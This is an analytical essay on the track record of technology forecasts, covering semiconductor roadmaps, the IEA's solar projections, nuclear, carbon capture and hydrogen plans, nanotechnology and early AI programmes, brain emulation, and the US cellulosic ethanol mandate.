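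Forecasts of clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, were far too high. The 2001 ITRS listed 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) for 2001, 6.7 for 2007, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. Kyu, writing after 2016, gives current speeds as often above 3 GHz, roughly a tenth of the 2016 figure. Intel's technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, was even further off in 2002, when he forecast 30 GHz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*.

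Clock speed had been doubling with each chip generation. Kahng explains that half of this gain came from faster transistors and half from doing less work in each cycle. In 2001, his group saw that the work done in each cycle could not be cut much further, so they lowered their long-range forecast of clock speed growth to the rate from faster transistors alone, about 17% a year. They underestimated the problem of heat. Engineers had been lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat from each square centimetre constant. But transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off, so the voltage couldn't keep falling, and faster clocks made chips hotter.

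The engineers knew about leakage, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues had described in 1974, and Kahng noted in his slides that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. Yet the clock-speed forecasts did not take the power limit into account until 2007, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online research note that compares the roadmap's editions. That year the design group cut the forecast growth rate to about 8%, and by 2011 it had cut the rate to 4%. The forecasts made before 2007 were in effect conditional on a solution to the power problem that nobody had yet found.

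The ITRS editions describe their numbers as targets, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the process. That could excuse the clock speed forecasts, but the feature sizes would then deserve less credit as predictions too.

The Semiconductor Industry Association released the last ITRS in July 2016. The roadmap forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because further shrinking would not be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Rising costs had also reduced the number of participants. Kyu notes that the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. The few companies still at the leading edge each had a secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with their rivals', according to Semiconductor Digest. The engineering society IEEE runs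 a successor to the ITRS. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), published a year before the ITRS's forecast end date for shrinking, includes a chart titled "Moore's Law continues unabated".

### Did the roadmap cause its own success?

Mollick argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) that the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore himself said that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Moore's companies, Intel could keep shrinking its chips only if its suppliers had the materials and machines ready in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law and created the roadmaps to set the pace.

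The timing offers some support for this. Kyu found that breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to get from a recognised problem to mass production, which is too long for a supplier to wait for orders. The pace also quickened after the roadmaps began. By Kyu's dates, Intel's processors went from 1.5 to 0.8 micrometres between 1985 and 1993, less than two generations in over seven years. Microprocessors advanced by nearly five generations between 1995 and 2006. But demand for faster processors was also growing strongly, so the roadmap can't explain all of the acceleration.

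Other evidence counts against the stronger claim that the roadmap created the trend. Moore's law had already held for about 25 years when the industry wrote its first national roadmap. Many of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data got cheaper by 5 to 10% a year before 1972, with no industry roadmap of this kind, though chips improved much faster. Chip companies also met the roadmap's targets years early, which they should not have done if they were simply following its timetable. They may have been racing to beat a date their rivals could see, but in that case competition drove much of the progress. Kyu, who started from the hypothesis that the roadmaps mattered, found that they contained no plans for carrying out research and served only as guides.

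Clock speed is the clearest evidence that coordinating around a forecast doesn't guarantee it will come true, since the chip industry did so and still missed the forecast by a factor of about ten. The roadmap probably helped suppliers prepare for improvements that were physically possible and that customers would pay for. How much it sped up those improvements is unknown, because there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against.

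### When a trend is a poor guide

The most common reason to distrust a forecast is a short record. Way and colleagues got less accurate forecasts for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, than for solar power, wind or batteries, because the data were few and erratic. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, adds that besides the learning rate, it is uncertain whether experience with one type lowers the cost of another. Suppose factories have built one gigawatt of each of two types, and then build another gigawatt of the first. If experience isn't shared, production of the first type has doubled, and at a 20% learning rate its cost falls by 20%. If experience is shared, the combined production has grown by only half, and the cost falls by 12%. Both assumptions are defensible, and a few years of data aren't enough to choose between them. The record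 for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is also short, starting with models from 2019.

Physical limits end some trends, but some predicted limits, such as the floor costs for solar power, don't hold. The 1999 ITRS warned that a wall at 0.10 micrometres could block further shrinking by 2005, yet chips at 0.09 micrometres were on sale in 2004. Forecasters had good reasons to worry about both leakage and shrinking, but shrinking continued and only the rise in clock speeds stopped. Forecasters can at least check whether the numbers in a roadmap are compatible with one another. The clock speeds in the 2001 roadmap were not compatible with its power budget.

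A measure can also keep improving after it has stopped tracking what buyers want. Smaller features used to mean much faster clocks, so someone who extended the feature-size trend in 2001 would have predicted feature size correctly, but a clock speed inferred from it would have been far too high. The sizes themselves later became marketing names, which IEEE's 2020 roadmap calls "unrealistic node nomenclature". Farmer and Lafond's price record for television sets, by contrast, understates how much the technology improved because it doesn't account for better pictures.

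## Forecasts of how fast energy technologies spread

The best-known misjudgement of how fast an energy technology would spread is the underestimate of solar power in the IEA's World Energy Outlook. In edition after edition, the agency's main scenario showed the market for solar panels levelling off, but the market kept growing. Planners have also expected far more nuclear power, carbon capture and green hydrogen than anyone built.

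### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

The dispute is mostly about yearly additions of new capacity. Total capacity grows linearly if additions stay constant and exponentially if they rise by a fixed percentage each year.

In 2010 the IEA projected that the world would have 180 GW of solar in 2024. The world reached that total in January 2015, according to a study by LUT University in Finland and the Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA’s unrealistic renewable scenarios* reports this and adds that, in the main scenario of the IEA's 2015 outlook, yearly additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035. In the 2018 outlook, additions fell to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*.

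| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | About 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2015 | Additions below the 2013 level (38 GW) until at least 2035 | Almost 135 GW added in 2020 |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |
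| 2025 | Additions of about 540 GW a year to 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |

The 2050 comparison comes from *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). The article also reports that the IEA's 2024 outlook projected more than 16,000 GW of solar by 2050, about 11 times the figure the agency gave in 2015.

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made the pattern famous with a chart that plots each edition's projected additions against the actual ones. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection branches off as a nearly flat line. The energy analyst Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, points out that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but never seemed to change the slope.

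The latest projections look similar. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) says that solar PV additions rose by around 12% in 2025 to more than 600 GW, which implies roughly 540 GW in 2024. The 2025 Outlook projects the same yearly figure, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In effect, the agency projected that additions would stay for a decade at the level of the last full year it had data for.

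Extrapolating past growth would have produced a better forecast, though still a poor one. Annual solar additions nearly tripled between 2013 and 2019, from 38 GW to about 110 GW. The same growth rate over the next six years would have given about 320 GW for 2025, roughly half the actual figure. A forecast that assumed no growth after 2019 would have been too low by a factor of more than five.

### The study of every edition

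Three LUT researchers, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, compared all the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. In their summary for pv magazine, they write that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but that it greatly underestimated the growth of solar and wind. For most of the period, solar was too small for this error to affect the total much. In 2015 the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, put solar's share of the global energy mix at 0.1%.

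The study also covers the IEA's normative scenarios, in which solar capacity reaches at most 15.5 terawatts (TW) by 2050. The LUT group's own earlier modelling has 63.4 TW, so the researchers are evaluating the IEA's projections while producing competing ones. LUT had also worked on the Energy Watch Group's critical study in 2015. The researchers' view of what the IEA should project for 2050 depends on their model, although their comparison of old projections with outcomes does not.

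Their own forecast will soon be testable. They expect the world to start adding 1 TW of solar a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3 TW a year during the 2030s. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA's newest forecast is 3.6 TW in total for 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, which again implies flat annual additions.

### Why the lines were flat

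The most common explanation is that the IEA assumed government policy would stay fixed. In its Current Policies Scenario, support for solar ended when the existing laws expired. In the New Policies Scenario, its main scenario for years, governments renewed those laws but did little more. Koomey compared the scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions. In the 2017 edition, renewing expired policies almost doubled yearly solar installations by 2040, and in both editions a stronger set of climate policies roughly doubled them again. He concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power.

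Frozen policy can't fully explain a flat line, however. If existing policies had produced ten years of rapid growth, keeping them should have produced more growth. Koomey also found the flat line hard to reconcile with the learning curve, since the cost of panels has fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and cut the cost by 40 to 50%. The projection therefore implies that annual sales would not rise even as panels became that much cheaper.

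Cost assumptions probably made this worse, because the IEA's forecasts of solar costs were also too high. A third possibility is that the model limits growth. Many energy models cap the share of power from sun and wind to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. Koomey and his colleagues once found three layers of such caps in the US government's energy model, which kept wind power out even when they added a high carbon tax. Koomey suspects something similar at the IEA but doesn't show it, and he notes that a cap meant for high shares of solar should not restrict growth in a scenario's first year.

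The LUT researchers attribute the IEA's low solar projections to missing flexibility in its model. They say the model includes large utility-run batteries but leaves out batteries in homes and in electric cars that can feed power back to the grid. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario also makes limited use of surplus electricity to produce fuels. With fewer ways to use or store midday power, a model that minimises cost will include less solar. This could plausibly explain a low ceiling in 2050, but not why projected growth stopped immediately in editions published when solar supplied a tiny share of electricity.

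### The reply that these were not forecasts

The IEA has explained its low solar projections the same way for years. When a journalist asked about them in November 2015, Birol said that the agency bases its projections on the policies in place at the time and revises them when policies change. He added that in its climate-driven scenario "our solar numbers are on the dot", and that the projections for hydropower and wind had been equally good. The 2024 edition carries the same disclaimer as the 2025 one.

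The first part of this reply is fair. Governments did strengthen their policies after the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, so the condition behind the 2015 scenario did not hold. But the rest of the reply can be checked.

Weak policy assumptions do not fully explain the IEA's low solar forecasts. In *Hits and Misses*, the science policy researcher Pielke used the LUT group's data and found that actual solar additions had also far exceeded the normative scenarios, which assumed strong policies. This is worse for the IEA than the miss in the main scenario, because solar grew faster even though governments did less than the normative scenarios assumed. Birol's claim about wind also fails for the early editions, because wind capacity in 2010 was more than two and a half times what the IEA had projected in 2002, according to figures in RenewEconomy's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but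 still low-balls future growth*.

The IEA also publishes short-term outlooks for renewables that it does call forecasts. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by 25% over figures it had published six months earlier. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* reports that the agency then expected solar additions to pass 160 GW by 2022. Even this forecast was too cautious, as the world added 173 GW in 2021 on the slightly broader count of the IEA's photovoltaic research programme. The assumption that policies stay unchanged is a weak explanation for this miss, because few new laws can change what gets built within a year.

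The International Energy Agency (IEA) sometimes revises its forecasts downwards. In October 2025 it cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, and solar made up more than 70% of the cut. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* attributes most of the cut to China, where the solar forecast fell by 129 GW, and the United States, where it fell by 140 GW. Higher forecasts for India, the Middle East and parts of Europe partly offset these cuts. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* reports that the US forecast fell by almost 40% for solar and almost 60% for wind, because tax credits would end early and the government had restricted permits on federal land.

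This revision supports part of Birol's argument, since a policy change can clearly slow the growth of solar power in a large country. The first result still exceeded the IEA's forecast, with more than 600 GW added in 2025 against an expected total of nearly 600 GW. That result is weak evidence about the years up to 2030, and some outside analysts are more cautious than the IEA. The consultancy GlobalData expected 4.8 TW of solar by the end of 2030, while the IEA's 2025 forecast implies about 5.8 TW.

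The IEA has also changed how it presents uncertainty. Its 2024 edition had a chapter on what would happen if, for instance, electric cars sold more slowly. In 2025 it brought back the Current Policies Scenario, and in 2026 it added a case in which countries respond more strongly to the oil and gas crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, as Evans describes. More scenarios help only if the actual outcome falls within their range, and nearly all the earlier solar scenarios were too low.

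### Nuclear power, carbon capture and green hydrogen

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had 104 that year, about a tenth of the number projected. Utilities cancelled nearly half the reactors they had ordered.

Part of the error arose because planners expected electricity use in the United States to keep growing rapidly. It had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that would have multiplied it by six between 1973 and 2000, but it only about doubled. This difference explains at most a factor of three in the tenfold error. Most of the rest arose because reactors took longer to build and cost more than utilities had expected, so coal plants took much of the remaining market.

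According to Pielke, nuclear power has also fallen short of every normative scenario the IEA has published since 2010. This is weaker evidence than the American case, because those scenarios describe what would meet a climate goal if governments acted, and most didn't. Pielke allows that the IEA may have been early rather than wrong. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that nearly 90 GW of nuclear capacity was under construction in mid-2026, the most in more than 35 years. Some of these plants may never operate, since the American utilities abandoned some reactors after they had started building.

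Sven Teske of the University of Technology Sydney reviewed the Outlooks from 2000 to 2020 and found that the IEA had overestimated nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. He thinks the agency is biased towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. The direction of the errors is consistent with that bias, but also with simply trusting familiar technologies more than new ones. Teske, like the LUT group, produces competing scenarios with far more renewable energy.

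Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and storing it underground. In a 2009 roadmap, the IEA called for 100 large projects by 2020 and more than 3,000 by 2050. In a new edition in 2013, once it was clear that few projects were coming, it lowered the 2020 milestone to at least 30. In 2020 there were 26 commercial facilities in operation, close to the revised milestone but only about a quarter of the original. They could capture about 40 million tonnes a year, roughly a thousandth of the world's emissions from energy. Most of them sold the gas to oil companies, which pump it into old fields to force out more oil.

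Green hydrogen is made by electrolysers that run on renewable electricity. Most plans for it come from companies, which announce a project with a size and a starting year. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024) compared announcements for 2022 and 2023 with the projects that companies completed. The final version, published in 2025, followed 190 projects over three years and found that companies had finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023.

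Announced capacity kept growing even though companies missed almost all of their planned dates. Companies had 422 GW planned for 2030, nearly three times as much as three years before and more than the 350 GW in a typical scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. If only 7% of the 422 GW were finished on time, the world would have about 30 GW in 2030. This estimate is crude because projects that miss one date can still be finished before 2030, but it is a better starting point than the announcements.

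Hydrogen production would have to grow at least 190-fold to reach 350 GW by 2030, more than doubling every year for seven years. Solar capacity grew about 13-fold between 2015 and 2025, or 29% a year, and that was the fastest large expansion in the energy industry. A small industry can grow faster than a large one for a while, but anyone who expects 350 GW still needs to explain why hydrogen would grow several times as fast as solar did.

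### Net Zero by 2050

In May 2021 the IEA published *Net Zero by 2050*, a roadmap with more than 400 milestones for cutting the world's net carbon dioxide emissions from energy to zero by 2050. It is a normative scenario, so a missed milestone doesn't mean the agency predicted badly. But the milestones can be scored as targets, and some of the most prominent have come due.

| Milestone | Due | Position |
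|---|---|---|
| No approvals of new coal plants without carbon capture | 2021 | Missed. China alone began building more than 90 GW in 2024 |
| No approvals of new oil and gas fields | 2021 | Missed. The United States approved a large one in Alaska in 2023 |
| No sales of new fossil fuel boilers | 2025 | Missed. Shops still sell them in most countries |
| Emissions down to about 30 billion tonnes a year | 2025 | Missed. They were nearly 38 billion in 2024 and had not fallen by 2025 |
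| 630 GW of solar added a year | 2030 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
| 390 GW of wind added a year | 2030 | About 160 GW in 2025 |
| Electric cars at 60% of car sales | 2030 | More than a fifth in 2024 |

None of the four milestones already due was reached. This makes the roadmap look worse than it has been, because three of the four required governments to ban something, two of them in the year the roadmap came out. The IEA set most of the milestones for building things for 2030. Solar has nearly reached its milestone five years early, while wind still needs to more than double from a record year.

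Readers also disagree about what the oil and gas milestone means. In the scenario, demand falls so quickly that existing fields are enough. The milestone can therefore be read as a conditional claim, which is untested because demand hasn't fallen. Many campaigners and investors read it as an instruction to stop drilling regardless of demand, which failed immediately because drilling continued.

The IEA updated the pathway in 2023 and again in 2024, after emissions had reached another record. It kept the end date at 2050. A roadmap of this kind can't miss its end date until that date arrives, however unlikely success has become, but the delay means emissions must fall faster. According to Evans and Viisainen, the 2024 version required emissions in 2030 to be 33% below their 2023 level, a cut of about 5.6% a year for seven years. If emissions in 2026 are still at their 2023 level, reaching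 the same goal would take cuts of 9.5% a year for four years.

In the 2026 edition, warming no longer stays below 1.5°C because of the delay. Evans reports that it would reach 1.7°C and stay above the limit for decades before coming back down by 2100. He also reports that emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming.

### Small units, large plants and willing buyers

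One explanation for the contrast between solar and nuclear power is the size of the unit. A gigawatt of solar takes two million 500-watt panels, while a gigawatt of nuclear power is typically a single reactor. Factories make panels by the million, so they can test a small improvement within weeks and copy it everywhere. Reactor builders get few chances to repeat a design, and they do much of the work on site, where rules and problems vary by location. Small units also reduce financial risk, because a developer who runs short of money can sell power from a half-finished solar farm but not from a half-finished reactor.

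Batteries fit this explanation well. In 2022 the IEA expected 1,296 GW of battery storage by 2050, according to Evans and Viisainen. In 2024 it expected 1,630 GW by 2030. Carbon capture also fits, because engineers have to design most capture plants around a particular factory or power station.

Plans for green hydrogen failed more badly than those for carbon capture, even though factories can mass-produce electrolysers in much the same way as batteries. The likely reason is a lack of buyers. A new solar farm sells electricity, which everyone already uses, and a household with rooftop panels buys less from the grid. According to the IEA, people in Pakistan added around 10 GW of solar in 2025, almost all of it in small systems of this kind. But a steelmaker has little reason to buy green hydrogen while fossil fuels are cheaper, unless a government pays the difference or taxes fossil fuels.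 Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimated that, without a carbon price, completing all the announced projects would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had offered.

Ready demand isn't enough either. Utilities cancelled the American reactors even though they would have produced ordinary electricity. Solar and batteries, which exceeded their projections, had both advantages, while each of the disappointments lacked at least one. Critics noticed this pattern afterwards in a handful of famous cases, so it deserves less trust than a rule written down in 1970 and then tested.

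Several cases fit poorly. France built large reactors quickly, raising nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth in the mid-1970s to about three quarters by 1990. A single state-owned utility ordered long series of nearly identical plants, which gave the builders some of the repetition of factory work. Wind turbines are made in factories but are enormous, and their record is mixed. The IEA's early projections for wind were far too low, but in 2025 it cut its forecast of offshore wind growth by 27%, proportionally the largest cut for any renewable technology. Forecasts for solar in the United States fell sharply once the government withdrew its support, despite the technology's advantages. Cellulosic ethanol, a motor fuel made from straw and wood, had a huge existing fuel market and a law requiring companies to use it, but hardly anyone could make it at a viable price.

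## Dates set for technologies not yet invented

When the IEA's analysts projected solar power in 2010, they had decades of data on panel prices and sales. Planners who set a date for an invention have no such record to extend. They know what the technology should do, and perhaps most of the steps towards it, but there is at least one step that nobody has done yet, or done at a usable price.

### Nanotechnology

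Nanotechnology deals with structures up to about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Its most ambitious branch is atomically precise manufacturing, in which programmable machines would build products with every atom in its intended place. Living cells already do something similar when they make proteins. *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap from Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute, describes a path from those natural machines to artificial factories. Battelle is a research contractor that helps run several US national laboratories, and Foresight is a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. The editors included Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous in 1986.

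The roadmap gives each level of capability a range of years counted from 2007.

| Level | Dates | Planned capability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Self-assembled structures of about 10 million atoms, made of DNA, protein and other parts; arrays of microscope tips that place atoms | DNA structures reached, tip arrays not |
| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Artificial molecular machines that build new polymers, about a gram per run | Missed |
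| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Molecular machines that build solid engineering materials | Not reached |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of such machines, making products as complex as the manufactured goods of 2007 | Not reached |

Only the first two date ranges have ended. The DNA structures were made on time, and in 2017 researchers in Munich reported structures of roughly 100 million atoms, ten times the planned size. But the prediction was fairly safe because, as the editors note in a sidebar, designers could already make ten-million-atom objects in 2007.

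Designed proteins also arrived, largely through a method that isn't in the roadmap. The editors described protein design as a computer search through a huge number of combinations and recommended better design software. Much of the later progress came from neural networks trained on protein structures that biologists had collected over decades. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures.

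The artificial machines have not been built. The closest to Level 1 is a molecule that David Leigh's group in Manchester made in 2013, which joins three amino acids in a set order over many hours. A ribosome, the cell's own protein builder, adds several every second. Researchers can place or remove single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, as they could in 2007, but only on small patches of a surface. The roadmap gives dates for whole arrays of such tips, but has question marks for the size and quantity of their products.

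The roadmap's editors knew that basic data were missing. In 2006 the National Research Council reviewed the US nanotechnology programme for Congress and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that this kind of manufacturing would reach. It recommended funding experimental demonstrations. The editors mention the review, but then mostly assume that error rates and energy use will be about the same as in living cells. Five pages after the table of dates, they add that the lack of concrete designs limits what anyone can conclude about "development times, costs, and so forth".

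The roadmap was also wrong about what would create demand for atomic precision. It predicted that keeping up Moore's law would require it, probably within 15 years, but in 2022 chip makers were still shrinking transistors with light-based printing. The roadmap called for action but had no research budget of its own, so its defenders can blame its failed predictions on a lack of money, and we can't tell from the record whether they are right.

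Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation, a chief architect of the government's nanotechnology programme, had drawn up a more official timetable in 2004. A slide from the National Nanotechnology Initiative shows passive nanostructures beginning in 2000, active ones around 2005, three-dimensional nanosystems around 2010 and molecular nanosystems around 2015 to 2020. Start dates like these are easy to meet because they specify no minimum quantity. Nanowerk lists transistors among the examples of the 2005 generation, and chips with 90-nanometre features had gone on sale in 2004. The last generation is more demanding, because each molecule in a system is meant to have its own structure and role. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* describes the generations as stages of "industrial prototyping and early commercialization", and molecular nanosystems are late by that standard.

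The best-known forecast from this period, a nanotechnology market of $1 trillion a year by 2015, probably came true. According to *The long view of nanotechnology development*, the market was about $250 billion in 2009, so it had to grow by 26% a year to reach the forecast. The consultancy Lux Research put it at $731 billion in 2012, after which it needed to grow by only 11% a year. However, these totals count the full price of any product with a nanoscale component, including ordinary electronics. The market could reach $1 trillion without any molecular machines, so the forecast's success would not be evidence for the dates in either timetable.

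### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason as well as calculate. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* dates a committee's study of the idea from 1979 and its presentation to foreign researchers to October 1981. The planners wanted machines that could understand speech, translate between languages and answer questions from a store of knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from facts and rules, and planned hardware with many processors working in parallel. The target speed was 100 million to 1 billion logical steps a second. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young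 engineers.

By 1992 the Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project had working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but they could not converse or translate as planned. Hardly anyone wanted to buy them, since ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) put the economic impact at "probably close to zero". He argued that economic impact was the wrong test for basic research and that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. As a scientist, he praised the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software, and the gains from parallel processing.

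The evaluation workshop Bibel reported to was far from neutral. Shapiro (1992), another invited evaluator, compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. By his account, logic programming researchers stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to extend it. The reviewers knew the subject best, but many would also have benefited from more funding for it.

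Bibel also forecast that the economic impact would probably be enormous in the long run. More than thirty years later, parallel processing is essential to AI and logic programming is a niche. Good machine translation arrived around 2016, 24 years after the project ended, and general conversation in 2022, 30 years after. Both came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, an approach the plan did not include.

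The Japanese project alarmed American officials. In October 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. A document for Congress, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, suggested that the military might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles". DARPA organised the work around a self-driving land vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a battle adviser for aircraft carrier groups. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that the agency chose applications that seemed likely to be possible with its planned technology and would intrigue the armed services. Because the goals were partly meant to win support, there is less reason to treat them as forecasts.

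DARPA scheduled a harder demonstration of each application every year. The land vehicle passed its first in May 1985 by following about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) is the project engineers' account of it. By 1987 the vehicle could reach about 20 km/h on a test road, but it still had trouble with shadows and changing light, and DARPA wound the project down soon afterwards. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls the vehicle the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving. The vehicle was still far from able to carry out the reconnaissance and attack missions in the document for Congress, and driverless taxis did not open to the general public until 2020.

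Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history, puts the extra spending at about $1 billion over ten years. He credits the programme with technical successes but not with machine intelligence. The plan assumed that better chips would allow better computer architectures, which would allow better AI software and then the applications. Faster chips came more or less on schedule, but software that could make sense of an unfamiliar scene did not, and nobody had an earlier record from which to estimate when it would.

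### The brain emulation roadmap

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to build a software copy that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, lists 20 capabilities needed to scan brains, turn the scans into models and run the models. It orders the milestones from a simple worm through insects, mice and larger mammals to a human, but doesn't date them.

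"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) extended Moore's law to estimate when the hardware for emulating a human brain would be available. It projected that a $1 million computer would be fast enough to run a brain made of simplified neurons sometime between 2019 and 2042, and a more detailed electrical model between 2033 and 2068. It concluded that, if electrical models are enough, human brain emulation "should be possible before mid-century".

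The 2019 date was far too early. Meeting it required a computer capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and the first public supercomputer to reach that speed, Frontier, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The optimistic column was already too low on price for 2008. It lists a computer capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second at $1 million that year, but its footnote cites a real machine, Roadrunner, that cost about $100 million. The cautious date of 2042 may still prove right.

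*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the same subject seventeen years later, and the main requirements can be checked against its findings.

| Requirement in 2008 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Image a whole brain finely enough to see its synapses, the contacts between neurons | Met for worms, flies and young zebrafish. The largest samples from mice and humans are about a cubic millimetre |
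| Trace neurons and find synapses automatically | Largely met for flies, though people still have to correct the results |
| Work out from the scan how each cell and synapse functions | Not met |
| Enough computing power | Met for insects. Trials with very simplified neurons have approached human scale |
| A simulated body and environment | Basic versions exist for small animals |
| Emulate a simple worm, then an insect that can learn | Not met |

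Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to brain emulation would be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is instead a lack of experimental data. A scan shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next. Measuring that requires recordings from a living animal, and no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, researchers have recorded about half at once.

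Forecasters have been wrong before about simulating the nematode worm. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to simulate an invertebrate brain immediately. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that he abandoned his project in 2012 and that the problem was still open in 2025.

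In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that the model can't form memories, and the 2008 milestone for insects explicitly includes learning. In September an international team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, and hobbyists soon used it in demonstrations of flies playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The simulated fly playing Beat Saber had been trained so heavily on one piece of music that it barely used visual input.

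Sandberg and Bostrom were right about which parts would be difficult to predict. They warned that progress would be hardest to forecast in areas with few researchers and no large market. Their examples included measuring function and automatically identifying synapses. Measuring function is still the main gap. Finding synapses and tracing neurons went much better because brain mappers could use rapid advances in AI image recognition. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish.

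### The cellulosic ethanol mandate

In 2007 the US Congress required fuel companies to use cellulosic biofuel, mainly ethanol, in annual volumes rising to 16 billion gallons in 2022. Chemists had known for decades how to make ethanol from straw and wood, but nobody had a process cheap enough to compete. The law also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to lower that year's volume whenever it expected production to fall short.

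The EPA lowered the required volume every year. The figures below are in millions of gallons. *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) gives the volumes in the law and the reduced requirements up to 2013, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration gives those for 2019. The supply figures are approximate and based on the EPA's records of fuel credits.

| Year | Volume in the law | Reduced requirement | Supply |
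|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 410 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

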